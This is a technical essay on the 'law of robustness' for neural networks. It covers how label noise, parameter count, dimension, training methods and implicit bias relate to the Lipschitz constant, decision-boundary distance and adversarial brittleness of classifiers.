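If a small smooth model already captures the rule behind the labels, it needs extra parameters only to store the exceptions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong. Adding a bump at each of the 100 mislabelled examples takes about 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 parameters, or 10 per example in the full dataset. Each bump has to move the output by 2, from one label to the other, so L is about 2, and for that L the formula also gives 10 parameters per example. Comparing a model's size with nd, as Bubeck and Sellke do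 for real image data, therefore overstates how many parameters are needed when the labels are mostly clean.

### Stopping at the noise level

The law does not constrain a model whose training error is at or above the noise level. Suppose again that there are 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions with one label in ten wrong, so that σ² = 0.36, and that the model has 100,000 parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound on L is 6 for an exact fit, 3 at a training error of 0.18, 1 at 0.30, and zero at 0.36. The best predictor has that error of 0.36, and it may be both small and smooth.

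Bubeck and Sellke themselves note that one could avoid the need for a large model with early stopping, which means ending training before the model has fitted everything it can. But an average error of σ² doesn't guarantee a smooth model. A network may have fitted some of the wrong labels while still missing part of the rule, and the two effects can offset each other in the training error.

As evidence that the idea works, they cite *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). It describes what researchers now call robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising during adversarial training, but robust accuracy on new images starts to fall at some point. Stopping when robust accuracy on new images is near its peak gives a more robust model than training to the end.

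Bubeck and Sellke regard this as confirming their suggestion, but the connection is loose. Rice and colleagues chose when to stop training by measuring robust accuracy on held-out images, without estimating σ² or L. Also, adversarial training reduces the error on perturbed inputs, while the theorem concerns the error on the original inputs.

Later work supports the idea that robust overfitting comes from memorizing noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) divides the training images into those a model can learn robustly and those it can't, and randomly shuffles the labels of the unlearnable ones. The model still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the images with shuffled labels. Its robust accuracy on new images declined the same way as when all the labels were correct, so the model had apparently learned nothing useful from the correct labels on the unlearnable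 images. This fits Bubeck and Sellke's reading of σ² well, because correct labels are effectively random to a model that can't learn the pattern behind them.

Adversarial training may also add label noise, because a perturbed image keeps its original label at full confidence even if the perturbation has made the image ambiguous. According to an explanation in the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), memorizing these overconfident labels damages the boundary between classes.

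The inference needs memorized noise to explain brittleness after ordinary training, which is less clear. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cites a finding that memorizing mislabelled examples makes a model less robust. It also reports that memorizing some unusual but harmless examples improves accuracy on unperturbed images and hardly affects robustness. The 2024 survey concludes that memorization is probably not the source of adversarial vulnerability. It bases this on the theory that networks are vulnerable because they rely on fragile patterns in the data, and notes a lack of direct studies.

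People who care only about ordinary accuracy may have little reason to stop training early. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with heavy label noise and tracked their accuracy on new images during training. The larger and deeper networks did best once they had memorized all the noisy labels. The paper proposes the empirical hypothesis that large, deep image classifiers with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, although existing theory for shallow networks suggests that early stopping helps. If the hypothesis is right, developers of large image classifiers will usually train past the noise level, and the law will apply to their models as far as its other conditions hold.

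### Parameters per example

For a given dimension d, the lower bound √(nd/p) depends only on p/n, the number of parameters per training example. A larger model has a smaller bound only if its number of parameters has grown faster than its training set. The table shows the bound for three ways of scaling up from a million examples and 10 million parameters. It assumes 1,000 dimensions and exact fits to coin-flip labels, and it ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

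| Parameters p | n stays at 1 million | n grows as √p | n grows in proportion to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 (uninformative) | 1 | 10 |

With a fixed dataset, using 100 times as many parameters lowers the bound from 10 to 1. If the data grow as the square root of the parameters, the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many parameters and 100 times as many examples. One pass through the data takes roughly p × n operations, so this reduction takes a million times the computation, compared with 100 times for the fixed dataset. If parameters and data grow in proportion, the bound stays the same. If the data grow faster than the parameters, the bound rises. For example, 100 times the data and 10 times the parameters raise it from 10 to about 32.

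More generally, if n grows as p^a, the bound is proportional to p^(−(1 − a)/2). For a = 0.9, reducing the bound by a factor of ten would take 10^20 times as many parameters.

In the theorem, n is the number of independent examples, so repeated passes over the same data do not increase it, though they do let a model fit more of the noise. Image resolution can also change the dimension. Doubling the width and height of every image quadruples the number of coordinates, although the effective dimension may hardly change.

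Gwern writes that adversarial examples seem to weaken as parameters increase, but not necessarily under compute-optimal scaling, in which data grow along with parameters. Gwern estimates that training a 100-trillion-parameter model in the standard way would take at least as much data as there are parameters. Under the law's formula, increasing data and parameters together could leave the bound unchanged.

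Gwern proposes instead to train such a model on a small, carefully filtered collection of about 100 million words. That would give it a million parameters per word, an extreme version of the table's first schedule. But Gwern also expects the model to memorize little of its training data. A model that doesn't fit the noise isn't subject to the law, so the law gives no reason for it to be that large. Gwern's own reason for the size is that it would make it easier to move from memorized answers to a general solution during training.

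Adding parameters can also make a model steeper before it makes it smoother, because the law forces the most steepness on models just large enough to memorize their data. Suppose the data is a fixed set of a million noisy examples in 1,000 dimensions. A model with far fewer than a million parameters can't fit the noise, provided each parameter holds a moderate amount of information, so the law places no limit on how smooth it can be. At around a million parameters, a model can fit coin-flip labels exactly, and the lower bound on the steepness of such a fit is about 32. The bound falls to 10 at 10 million parameters and 1 at a billion.

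The bound also rises when a larger model fits more of the noise than its predecessor, unless the number of parameters per example increases enough to compensate.

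## What the Lipschitz constant measures and what it misses

A function with a large Lipschitz constant L can still be robust around almost every input, so a lower bound on L doesn't by itself show that a model is brittle in practice.

### Steep places and typical inputs

Take 10,000 random points on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. Suppose that the correct label is always +1 but that 1,000 of the recorded labels are −1. The following network fits every recorded label:

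f(x) = 1 − Σ 20 ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9)

The sum runs over the 1,000 mislabelled examples. Each neuron is active only in a small cap around its own example, where it lowers the output from 1 to −1. Replacing 20 with 2,000 and 0.9 with 0.999 makes the caps much narrower.

| | Wide caps | Narrow caps |
|---|---|---|
| L | 20 | 2,000 |
| Guaranteed radius where f = 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Share of the sphere where f is not flat | below 10^−350 | below 10^−1,300 |
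| Change that flips the answer at a typical new input | at least about 0.85 | at least about 0.90 |

The network with narrow caps has an L 100 times as large, yet it is slightly more robust at typical inputs. Both networks are fragile only near the 1,000 mislabelled examples, where a small change restores the correct answer. The guarantee from L holds for both networks, but it greatly understates their robustness almost everywhere.

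The average squared slope is also smaller for the network with narrow caps. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so a law of this kind has to concern the largest slope. The classical Poincaré inequalities bound the average squared gradient from below by a constant times the variance of the function, but this doesn't help here because the variance of a fit can also be exponentially small.

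A tiny average slope doesn't make a function robust, either. Bubeck and Sellke's three-layer counterexample is flat on at least nine tenths of the sphere, because its value changes only where some coordinate is close to zero. But in 1,000 dimensions, the smallest coordinate of a typical input has a magnitude of only about 0.00004, so a very small change can flip its sign and move the input into a region where the function may have the opposite value. A zero gradient at an input only rules out the effect of infinitesimal changes, while a small L also limits the effect of larger ones.

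### Distance to the decision boundary

For a classifier, the natural measure of robustness at an input is the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Von Berg and colleagues average this distance over the whole population and call the result class stability, S. Unlike L, S doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies L by 100 but changes no answers, so S stays the same. S doesn't measure correctness, though. If a classifier always gave the same answer, no input would be near a boundary, even where that answer was wrong.

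In the example above, S is large because each region with the answer −1 is extremely small. A small model can't fit the mislabelled examples with regions that small. Suppose we fix N classifiers before drawing the data, and one of them answers −1 on a share q of the sphere. The chance that it answers −1 at all 1,000 mislabelled examples is q^1,000. For any of the N classifiers to have a realistic chance of this, its q must be at least about N^(−1/1,000). With log N = 10,000, this is e^(−10), or about one input in 22,000.

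Under isoperimetry, almost every input is close to even such a small region. The distance from x to the region is a function of x with Lipschitz constant 1, and it is zero on the region, so its average is at most √(2κ log(2/q)/d), where κ is the isoperimetry constant. With κ = 1, this bound is 0.15. It rises to 0.45 for log N = 100,000 and to 1.4 for log N = 1,000,000. So on data like these, a small model that memorizes wrong labels is brittle at typical inputs as well as where it is steepest.

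Von Berg and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. It considers N classifiers with log N at least n, inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, and enough examples. Write R* for the smallest error on new data that any classifier in the class achieves. With high probability, every classifier whose training error is at most R* − ε then has

S < max( (3C/ε) √(κ log N / (nd)), √((8κ/d) log(6C/ε)) )

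where C is a fixed number. In high dimensions, the first term usually dominates. Keeping S at a constant level then takes log N of order nd, the same cost as keeping L bounded. The theorem covers ordinary digital networks, for which log N is at most proportional to p.

Peter describes the same paper as proving that S is at most of order log N / (n√d), so a constant S would require log N of order only n√d. Both descriptions are accurate, because von Berg and colleagues prove two bounds. The weaker one, which Peter quotes, holds for all classifiers. The sharper one assumes that the set of inputs is connected and the inputs labeled +1 form a closed set, one that includes its own boundary. Ignoring constants, for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the weaker bound allows a constant S once log N reaches about 316,000, while the sharper bound requires 10 million.

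The two extra conditions are probably unnecessary. The argument with the region of size q uses neither. The proof by von Berg and colleagues requires the signed distance to the boundary (positive for one answer, negative for the other) to have a slope of at most 1. Without any conditions, that slope is still at most 2. If x and x′ get different answers, neither can be farther than ‖x − x′‖ from the other class, so their signed distances differ by at most 2‖x − x′‖. The factor of 2 changes only the constant, so order nd is the better reading of the result.

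The theorem also treats noise differently from the original law. R* depends on the class of classifiers as well as the labels, so if no classifier in the class can represent the true rule, R* can be positive even when every label is correct. This makes precise Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that "noise" might include the difficult part of a problem. For a real network, however, R* is unknown. It is the error of the best possible weights, which may be much lower than the error training achieves.

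Isoperimetry also limits how large S can be, however many parameters the model has. On the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a classifier that gives each of two answers to half of the inputs has an S of at most about 0.1. S can be large only if one answer dominates overall, or if the data are a mixture and one answer dominates within each component.

For classes with real-valued parameters, von Berg and colleagues use a different measure: the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which can never exceed S. They need it because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse the answers. For example, if the score is w × tanh(x), moving w from slightly above zero to slightly below it reverses almost every answer, although the boundary stays at x = 0. A net of parameter settings therefore can't control the answers. With the new measure, they again find that the number of parameters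 needed is of order nd.

They also trained networks to at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks had four or eight hidden layers, with widths from 128 to 2,048 for fully connected networks and up to 1,024 for convolutional ones. To estimate S, they attacked each test image and recorded the smallest successful change. S rose with width and then levelled off, roughly following test accuracy, while the usual measures based on the size of the weights didn't follow test accuracy. The pattern for S also held on MNIST when the activations jumped between two values, even though such networks have no finite Lipschitz constant.

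These experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, which allows wider networks to have a larger S but doesn't guarantee it. But they don't test the predicted rate, since they used the ordinary, mostly correct labels. Attacks can also overestimate a distance by missing a closer boundary. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so many of the distances measure how much an image must change to alter a wrong answer.

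In a further experiment on Gaussian data, S no longer rose steadily with width when the variance was large. Von Berg and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of size depends on isoperimetry. But increasing the variance only magnifies the data, which leaves the trade-off between n, d and p unchanged. The result is probably due to how the scale of the inputs affects training or the attacks.

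### Other losses

The original theorem measures training error by squared error, while most classifiers train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded class. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, extend the law to a family of losses that includes both, known as Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function φ:

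D(y, f) = φ(y) − φ(f) − ∇φ(f) · (y − f)

Choosing φ(y) = y² gives squared error. For all these losses, the best prediction at an input is the average label g(x), so "below the noise level" is still well defined. When one label in ten is wrong, the noise level is 0.36 for squared error on labels of +1 and −1, and about 0.33 for cross-entropy.

The proof changes little. For a label y = g + z, where z is the noise, the definition gives

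D(y, f) = D(y, g) + D(g, f) − z · (∇φ(f) − ∇φ(g))

Since D(g, f) can't be negative, a model's output again has to correlate with the noise for its loss to fall below the noise level. For cross-entropy with two classes, ∇φ(f) is the log-odds, the score a network computes before converting it to a probability.

For a model with K outputs, the result is

L ≥ c ε √(nd) / (K √p)

up to a logarithm, with a constant c that depends on the loss. With 1,000 classes, the factor K makes the bound 1,000 times smaller. Peter's version for squared error loses only a factor of √K. The theorem of Das and colleagues also needs a loss that changes at a limited rate, which for cross-entropy requires predicted probabilities to stay away from zero.

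### Correct labels throughout a ball

Robust memorization, the weaker condition mentioned earlier, requires only that the model give every point within distance r of a training example that example's recorded label.

With coin-flip labels on isoperimetric data, classifying the whole ball of radius r around each training input correctly takes about as many parameters as keeping L small. A classifier fixed in advance defines two sets of inputs: those whose whole ball gets the answer +1 and those whose whole ball gets −1. Any input in one set is at least 2r from any input in the other, since otherwise their balls would overlap. By isoperimetry, one of the two sets has probability at most 2 exp(−dr²/(2κ)). The counting argument continues as before, with r in place of 1/L, and shows that log N must be at least of order ndr²/κ. The brittleness that the law predicts for small models therefore occurs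 at training examples, not only far from the data.

An older bound makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a class of functions can robustly fit any labels on any n inputs more than 2r apart, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. Without robustness, a VC dimension of order n is enough, up to a logarithmic factor.

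The factor d appears because two examples can determine the labels of d other points. One example is a corner y of the cube, where each coordinate is +1 or −1, and it has the label +1. The other is the opposite corner −y, with the label −1. They are 2√d apart, so each can have a ball of radius almost √d. The point e_j, with a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, lies √(d − 1) from whichever corner has +1 in coordinate j, so it is inside that corner's ball. A robust fit must give e_j that corner's label, so the choice of y determines the labels of all d points. Repeating this with n/2 pairs far from one another gives nd/2 such points.

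This argument works only if the balls nearly touch. Let ρ be the radius divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels, so that the closest balls with different labels touch at ρ = 1. *The Cost of Robustness* shows that the bound of order nd holds for ρ above √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9995 in 1,000 dimensions. For smaller ρ, the paper proves a VC dimension of order n/(1 − ρ²), or about 1.3n at ρ = 0.5 and 50n at ρ = 0.99.

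The number of parameters needed for a large VC dimension also depends on the network's depth. For ReLU networks with p parameters and a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension is at most of order p, up to a logarithmic factor, so a VC dimension of nd still requires roughly nd parameters. If the number of layers can grow, the VC dimension can be as large as order p², and the bound then requires only roughly √(nd) parameters, about 3,200 for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions.

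The same paper gives upper and lower bounds on the number of parameters for every radius. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the values for the worst possible set of 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions:

| ρ | Parameters necessary | Parameters sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 1 million |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 625 million |
| 0.9 | 810,000 | 6.6 billion |

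For ρ above about 1/√d, the number of parameters that suffices grows as nd²ρ⁴. Most of the necessary parameters are in the first layer. If that layer has m neurons, the output depends on the input only through m weighted sums. Suppose the origin has one label and the d points e_j have the other. For some e_j, shifting it and the origin by a combined distance of √(m/d) is enough to give both points the same m sums. A robust fit therefore needs at least ρ²d neurons in the first layer. At ρ = 0.5 and d = 1,000, that is 250 neurons with 1,000 weights each.

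This part of the bound stops growing with n once n exceeds d. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether a moderate radius requires d parameters per example for networks of unlimited depth and precision. The counting argument does answer this question for random labels when each parameter holds a moderate number of digits. The parameter counts given as sufficient are for the most difficult datasets, and random points on the sphere can need far fewer parameters. For such points, the earlier network with one neuron per example uses about 10 million parameters and gives the right sign within about 0.45 of each example.

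Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study how wide a ReLU network of any depth must be to memorize data robustly. If the width is fixed at some k below d, the radius that a network can guarantee for every dataset shrinks roughly as n^(−2/k). The known memorizing networks with the fewest parameters, about √n, have a width of 12, so a million times more data would cut their guaranteed radius by a factor of about ten. A width of order log n is necessary and sufficient to stop the radius from shrinking with n, but at that width the paper's general construction guarantees only a radius of order 1/√d times the distance between examples. A width of d + 6 is enough for every radius up to the limit if the network is deep enough.

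### The Barron norm

At least one measure of smoothness has no trade-off with size. The Barron norm of a two-layer ReLU network is roughly the sum, over all neurons, of the size of the neuron's output weight times the length of its input weight vector. Bubeck and Sellke cite a 2020 result by Bubeck, Eldan, Lee and Mikulincer that a two-layer network can have the best possible size and Barron norm at the same time.

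Extra neurons don't help, as a short calculation shows. Take n inputs of length 1, label each +1 or −1 by a coin flip, and ignore biases. If each input is multiplied by its label, the sum has a length of about √n. A single neuron with input weights of length 1 therefore has a correlation of at most about 2/√n with the labels, whatever the direction of those weights. A network with total weight B is a weighted sum of such neurons, so its correlation is at most about 2B/√n. An exact fit has a correlation of 1, so B must be at least about √n/2, however many neurons the network has.

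This calculation does not depend on the number of neurons, so for 10,000 examples, B must be at least about 50 whether the network has a hundred neurons or a million. The norm is also a poor measure of robustness, because it is an upper bound on L that can be far too high. The network with one neuron per example has L = 10 but a total weight of 100,000.

### Changes to pixels and changes of population

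The law measures changes to an image by their Euclidean length, while the usual CIFAR-10 test limits how much each colour value can change. The test allows all 3,072 values to change by 8/255, which gives a Euclidean length of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same length, 1.73, but exceeds the test's limit. Bubeck and Sellke believe a variant of the law holds for limits on each value.

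On random data, however, robustness to such changes can require far less than a factor of d more parameters. Suppose there are 10,000 Gaussian inputs with 1,000 coordinates of typical size 0.03, and a model uses only the first 40 coordinates. Almost certainly, every pair of examples differs by more than 0.03 in at least one of those 40. The model can then place a bump around each example that ends where any of the 40 coordinates has changed by 0.016. Its answer at a training example stays the same even when all 1,000 coordinates change by almost 0.016 at once, which is a change of Euclidean length 0.5. The model stores 41 numbers per example instead of about 1,000. But changing just one of the 40 coordinates by 0.016 brings its output to zero, so its Euclidean robustness is poor.

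Some datasets require much larger models. *The Cost of Robustness* constructs datasets for which the first layer needs at least the smaller of n − 1 and d neurons once the allowed change per coordinate exceeds half of the theoretical limit. This strengthens a 2024 result by Yu, Gao and Zhang, which showed that the width must be at least d, but only for larger changes and datasets with more than d examples.

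The law of robustness doesn't cover errors that arise when the population changes, such as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used on photographs taken at night, or when a hospital buys a different scanner. It concerns only L and the training error on examples from a single distribution. A small L helps if every new input lies very close to a familiar one. But two unrelated points on the unit sphere are about 1.4 apart, and even L = 1 guarantees an answer only within a distance of 1 from a familiar input. The relation between inputs and labels may also change, in which case an answer that stays the same can become wrong.

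Von Berg and colleagues also give no bound on errors when the data distribution changes. They cite theoretical work in which extra parameters help with such changes and other work in which extra parameters hurt.

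## Why a model of sufficient size can still be brittle

Take 100 random points on the unit sphere in 10,000 dimensions and label each one +1 or −1 by coin flip. Here nd is one million, and a two-layer network with 100 ReLU neurons has about that many parameters. It can fit the labels with

f(x) = Σ y_i ReLU(2 x_i · x − 1)

Each neuron responds only near its own example, and no change shorter than about 0.46 flips the answer at any of the 100 points. A simpler function also gets every label right:

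g(x) = Σ y_i x_i · x = v · x, where v = Σ y_i x_i

At each example, its own term equals the label and the other 99 terms mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.1. But v has length 10, so moving an example by 0.13 along v, towards the other class, flips the answer. The 100-neuron network can also represent g, using two neurons to compute ReLU(v · x) − ReLU(−v · x) and leaving the other 98 idle. The law of robustness allows a network of this size to be smooth, but whether it ends up closer to f or to g depends on training.

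### Random features and tangent models

A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training adjusts only the k output weights, so p = k. The model is a weighted sum of k fixed functions of the input, called features. Once k exceeds n, many choices of output weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the shortest weight vector.

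Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked how steep this fit is at a new input z drawn from the same distribution as the data. They define its sensitivity as

S(z) = ‖z‖ × ‖∇f(z)‖

where ∇f(z) is the gradient. Multiplying by the length of the input makes the result independent of the units, and for inputs of length 1 it is simply the slope at z. Unlike L, it describes a typical input instead of the worst one.

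If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the labels are noisy and k is much larger than both n and d, the model's sensitivity is provably at least of order n^(1/6), however large k becomes. The model therefore stays sensitive even when k exceeds nd, where the law's lower bound, √(nd/k), no longer rules out a smooth fit. The exponent of 1/6 is the worst case. When n is larger than d, the steps of the proof give a stronger bound of order d/√n, which is 10 for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires n to be well below d^(3/2) and the activation to have a non-zero average slope when its input is Gaussian.

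The last condition matters because, as features are added, the fit approaches one particular function of the data, and adding more only brings it closer to that function. If the average slope of the activation isn't zero, this limiting function contains a multiple of g, whose slope is about √n when n is below d. An even activation, such as ψ(u) = u², takes the same value at u and −u, so its average slope is zero and the linear part vanishes. The leading part is then closer to Σ y_i (x_i · x)², whose slope at a typical new input is about 2√(n/d). In the example with 100 points, that slope is 0.2 instead of 10.

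Bombari and colleagues found the same difference in experiments with 400 to 1,600 examples, on 1,000-dimensional Gaussian data and on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the Gaussian data, the sensitivity of models with the S-shaped activation tanh levelled off as k grew, while the sensitivity of models with u² kept falling. Sensitivity was also much higher with tanh on the real images.

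A neural tangent kernel (NTK) model starts from an ordinary two-layer network with random weights. If every weight moves only slightly during training, the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The NTK model replaces the network with this linear approximation, which has one parameter for each first-layer weight. With 2k neurons and d inputs to each, the number of parameters p is 2kd.

For even activations, Bombari and colleagues prove that the tangent model's sensitivity is at most of order

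log k × √(nd/p)

when n is at most of order k. This matches the law's lower bound up to the logarithm, so p only slightly above nd is enough for a sensitivity that stays bounded. The theorem also assumes that k is at most of order d, however, which limits the matching bound to datasets with at most about as many examples as dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many training images as coordinates. When there are more examples than neurons, the proven bound is of order n/k, again with a logarithm, while the law's is √(n/k).

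The result also holds for real two-layer networks whose starting weights are scaled so that training barely changes them. Bombari and colleagues therefore regard it as settling the other half of the 2020 conjecture, that two-layer networks can reach √(n/k). But the conjecture is about L, and a low slope at typical inputs does not bound L.

Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, had already studied both kinds of model with an average measure of steepness, the square root of the mean squared gradient, because a large L need not make a function fragile in practice. For inputs spread uniformly over the unit sphere and noisy labels, he proves that the average steepness is at least of order

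(σ² − training error) × √n

up to logarithms. This holds for random-feature models with k in proportion to d, and for infinitely wide random-feature and tangent models when d exceeds n. An infinitely wide model has infinitely many parameters, so √(nd/p) would be zero, yet its steepness still grows as √n. For tangent models with k in proportion to d, the bound is √(n/k), the same as the law's.

Dohmatob's bounds apply only to functions of the form Σ c_i K(x_i, x), where K is a fixed measure of similarity that depends on the network's architecture. Standard training methods for these models always produce functions of this form. The bounds are therefore consistent with the earlier point that a function can fit noisy data with a tiny average gradient. Very narrow bumps would fit the data with a lower average gradient, but K is too broad to produce them.

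In both of these models, the features stay essentially fixed during training, so the models leave out much of what makes neural networks useful. A network that can change its first layer could in principle learn one neuron per example.

### What gradient descent prefers

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied two-layer ReLU networks in which training adjusts every weight. They assume the logistic or exponential loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With these losses, the weights keep growing after the network has classified every example correctly, because larger outputs always reduce the loss a little more. Earlier work had shown that the direction of the weights then approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

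minimize the sum of squared weights and biases, subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example

Training therefore favours the smallest weights that achieve a given margin. This preference is called implicit bias because no term in the loss specifies it.

Small weights don't imply robustness, as a simplified version of an example by Vardi and colleagues shows. The inputs have d = 10,000 coordinates, and example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive and half negative. One network gives each example a neuron ReLU(x_i/50 − 1), where x_i is coordinate i of the input, and another uses ReLU(x_i/100). Both output exactly +1 at positive examples and −1 at negative ones, and the second has smaller weights and no biases. Adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples switches on 5,000 neurons in the second network and lowers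 its output at a positive example by 5,000 × 0.04/100 = 2, from +1 to −1. This change has a length of 2.8, compared with 100 for the example itself. In the first network, the neurons for other examples stay off until their coordinates exceed 50, so flipping the answer takes a change of length at least 50.

Their theorem covers any training set of nearly orthogonal inputs in which both labels are common. For random inputs, this allows up to about √d/log d examples. In the limit, training then produces a network, whatever its width, that changes its answer when an example moves by a fraction of order 1/√n of its length, although there is a robust network that withstands moves of a constant fraction. The harmful direction is the vector v from the start of this section, which is the same for every example, apart from the sign, and for every network that training might reach.

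Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with coin-flip labels until the loss fell below 10^(−30). With as many examples as dimensions, raising the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the size of the perturbation that flipped the answers. For 1,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a network with 8,000 neurons has about eight million parameters, eight times nd. In other runs with up to d^(3/2) examples, far more than the theorem allows, a single small perturbation still flipped the answer at every example whose margin was near the smallest. Those examples made up at least 92% of the data.

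The result looks hard to reconcile with experiments by Bubeck and colleagues in which networks with one neuron per example kept a roughly constant maximum gradient as d grew. But the two groups used different losses and training methods, and Bubeck and colleagues measured gradients at new inputs instead of perturbing training examples. It is unclear which difference matters most, but a network's size alone evidently doesn't determine how close it comes to the law's bound.

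The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers robustness only at training examples and requires fewer examples than dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions by assuming that the data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and that all examples in a cluster share one label. Once there are somewhat more training examples than clusters, the network that training approaches classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Yet a change on the order of 1/√k of the input's length flips nearly all of its answers. A network with one neuron per cluster would be just as accurate and would withstand changes of about an eighth of the input's length. If the clusters are tight enough, even copying the label of the nearest training example is far more robust than using the trained network.

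Here the labels contain no noise, and a robust solution needs only one neuron per cluster, so the brittleness can't come from memorized noise or too few parameters. The theorem holds for any width. Frei and colleagues conclude that even if robustness requires overparameterization, the bias of training can keep a heavily overparameterized network from becoming robust.

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse gradient descent on such a network, starting from small random weights with the output layer fixed. They prove that each neuron comes to point towards an average of the cluster centres in its class instead of towards one centre. Their analysis covers a finite training time, which answers the objection that the earlier theorems describe a limit real training may approach extremely slowly.

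Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured this averaging and proposed a remedy. Suppose there are 100 clusters with orthogonal centres of length 1, 50 for each label. A neuron pointing at one centre responds to that cluster with strength 1 and to no others, so its total response is 1. A neuron pointing at the average of all 50 centres for a label responds to each of those clusters with strength only 0.14, but its total response is 7.1. Early in training, neurons tend to turn towards the direction with the largest total response, which here is the average.

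Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with an activation that, when inputs and weights have length 1, raises the response to a power. With a power of 3, the averaging neuron's response to each cluster falls to 0.003 and its total to 0.14, while the single-centre neuron's total stays at 1. With a power of 2, the two totals would tie. A classifier built from averaging neurons fails at a perturbation of about 0.1, while one built from single-centre neurons with the new activation withstands about 0.71. Min and Vidal prove these results only for the two classifiers they construct. They conjecture that training finds these classifiers, and support this with a preliminary analysis and experiments.

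Li and colleagues keep the same activation but change the labels. They prove that if a network is trained to predict an input's cluster instead of just its class, it learns the individual cluster centres, and the two-class classifier derived from it has the best possible order of robustness. They report that finer labels also made networks more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with ordinary training.

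These proofs concern two-layer networks and unusually tidy data, so they don't establish that the same bias explains the brittleness of large image models. They do refute the general claim that enough parameters lead to a robust solution whenever one exists. In these examples, changing the activation or the labels remedies the brittleness, but adding width doesn't help.

### Robust accuracy on new inputs

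A smooth fit may also be useless for prediction. At a new random point on the sphere, the network f from the start of this section almost certainly outputs zero, because the point is far from all 100 examples. No model could do better with coin-flip labels, but even when the labels follow a rule, robustness on the training set may not carry over to new data. This problem is known as robust generalization, and Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to their law a "fantastic" open problem.

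More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, begin with a short calculation. If an attacker can move an input by at most ρ, a function with Lipschitz constant L changes by at most Lρ. A model with a training error of σ² − ε therefore has a training error under attack of at most

(√(σ² − ε) + Lρ)²

No model can have an expected error below σ² on new data, whether or not it is attacked. Under attack, the gap between training error and error on new data is therefore at least σ² minus the expression above. With one label in ten wrong, σ² is 0.36. A model that fits every label with L = 2 has a training error of at most 0.04 under attacks of radius 0.1, but its error on new data is at least 0.36, so the gap is at least 0.32. If a model stops at a training error of 0.30, the bound no longer guarantees a gap once Lρ exceeds about 0.05.

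The gap, which is largest for the smoothest fits, arises because memorized noise makes the training error misleadingly low. Even the best possible predictor has an error of at least 0.36 on new data. The calculation still shows that when the labels are noisy, a low robust training error, which smoothness makes easy to achieve, is weak evidence of how a model will perform on new inputs.

More and colleagues then use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. A large gap is possible only if the losses under attack have high complexity, and More and colleagues prove that this complexity is at most eight times that of the smooth functions. This gives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d), the same order that Wu and colleagues found for ordinary errors. Like that bound, it doesn't include the number of parameters. When More and colleagues consider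 only functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the attack radius ρ. Neither version shows whether a larger model would have better robust accuracy, so most of the open problem remains.

Robust learning can also require more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for a simple model in which each class has a Gaussian distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, and an unknown pattern θ assigns +1 or −1 to each. An input with label y = ±1 is yθ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 in every coordinate. A learner can multiply a single labelled example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are a poor estimate of θ, but because the classifier sums over all 10,000 coordinates, it still classifies more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

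An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the classifier's score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. These weights are mostly noise and average about 4.1 in size, so the attack cancels the average score and accuracy falls to around a half. A classifier using the true θ, whose weights all have size 1, would lose only a quarter of its average score and still classify almost every input correctly. Averaging ten labelled examples removes enough noise to make the learner robust. In the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, where the noise may grow with d, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy can require on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method.

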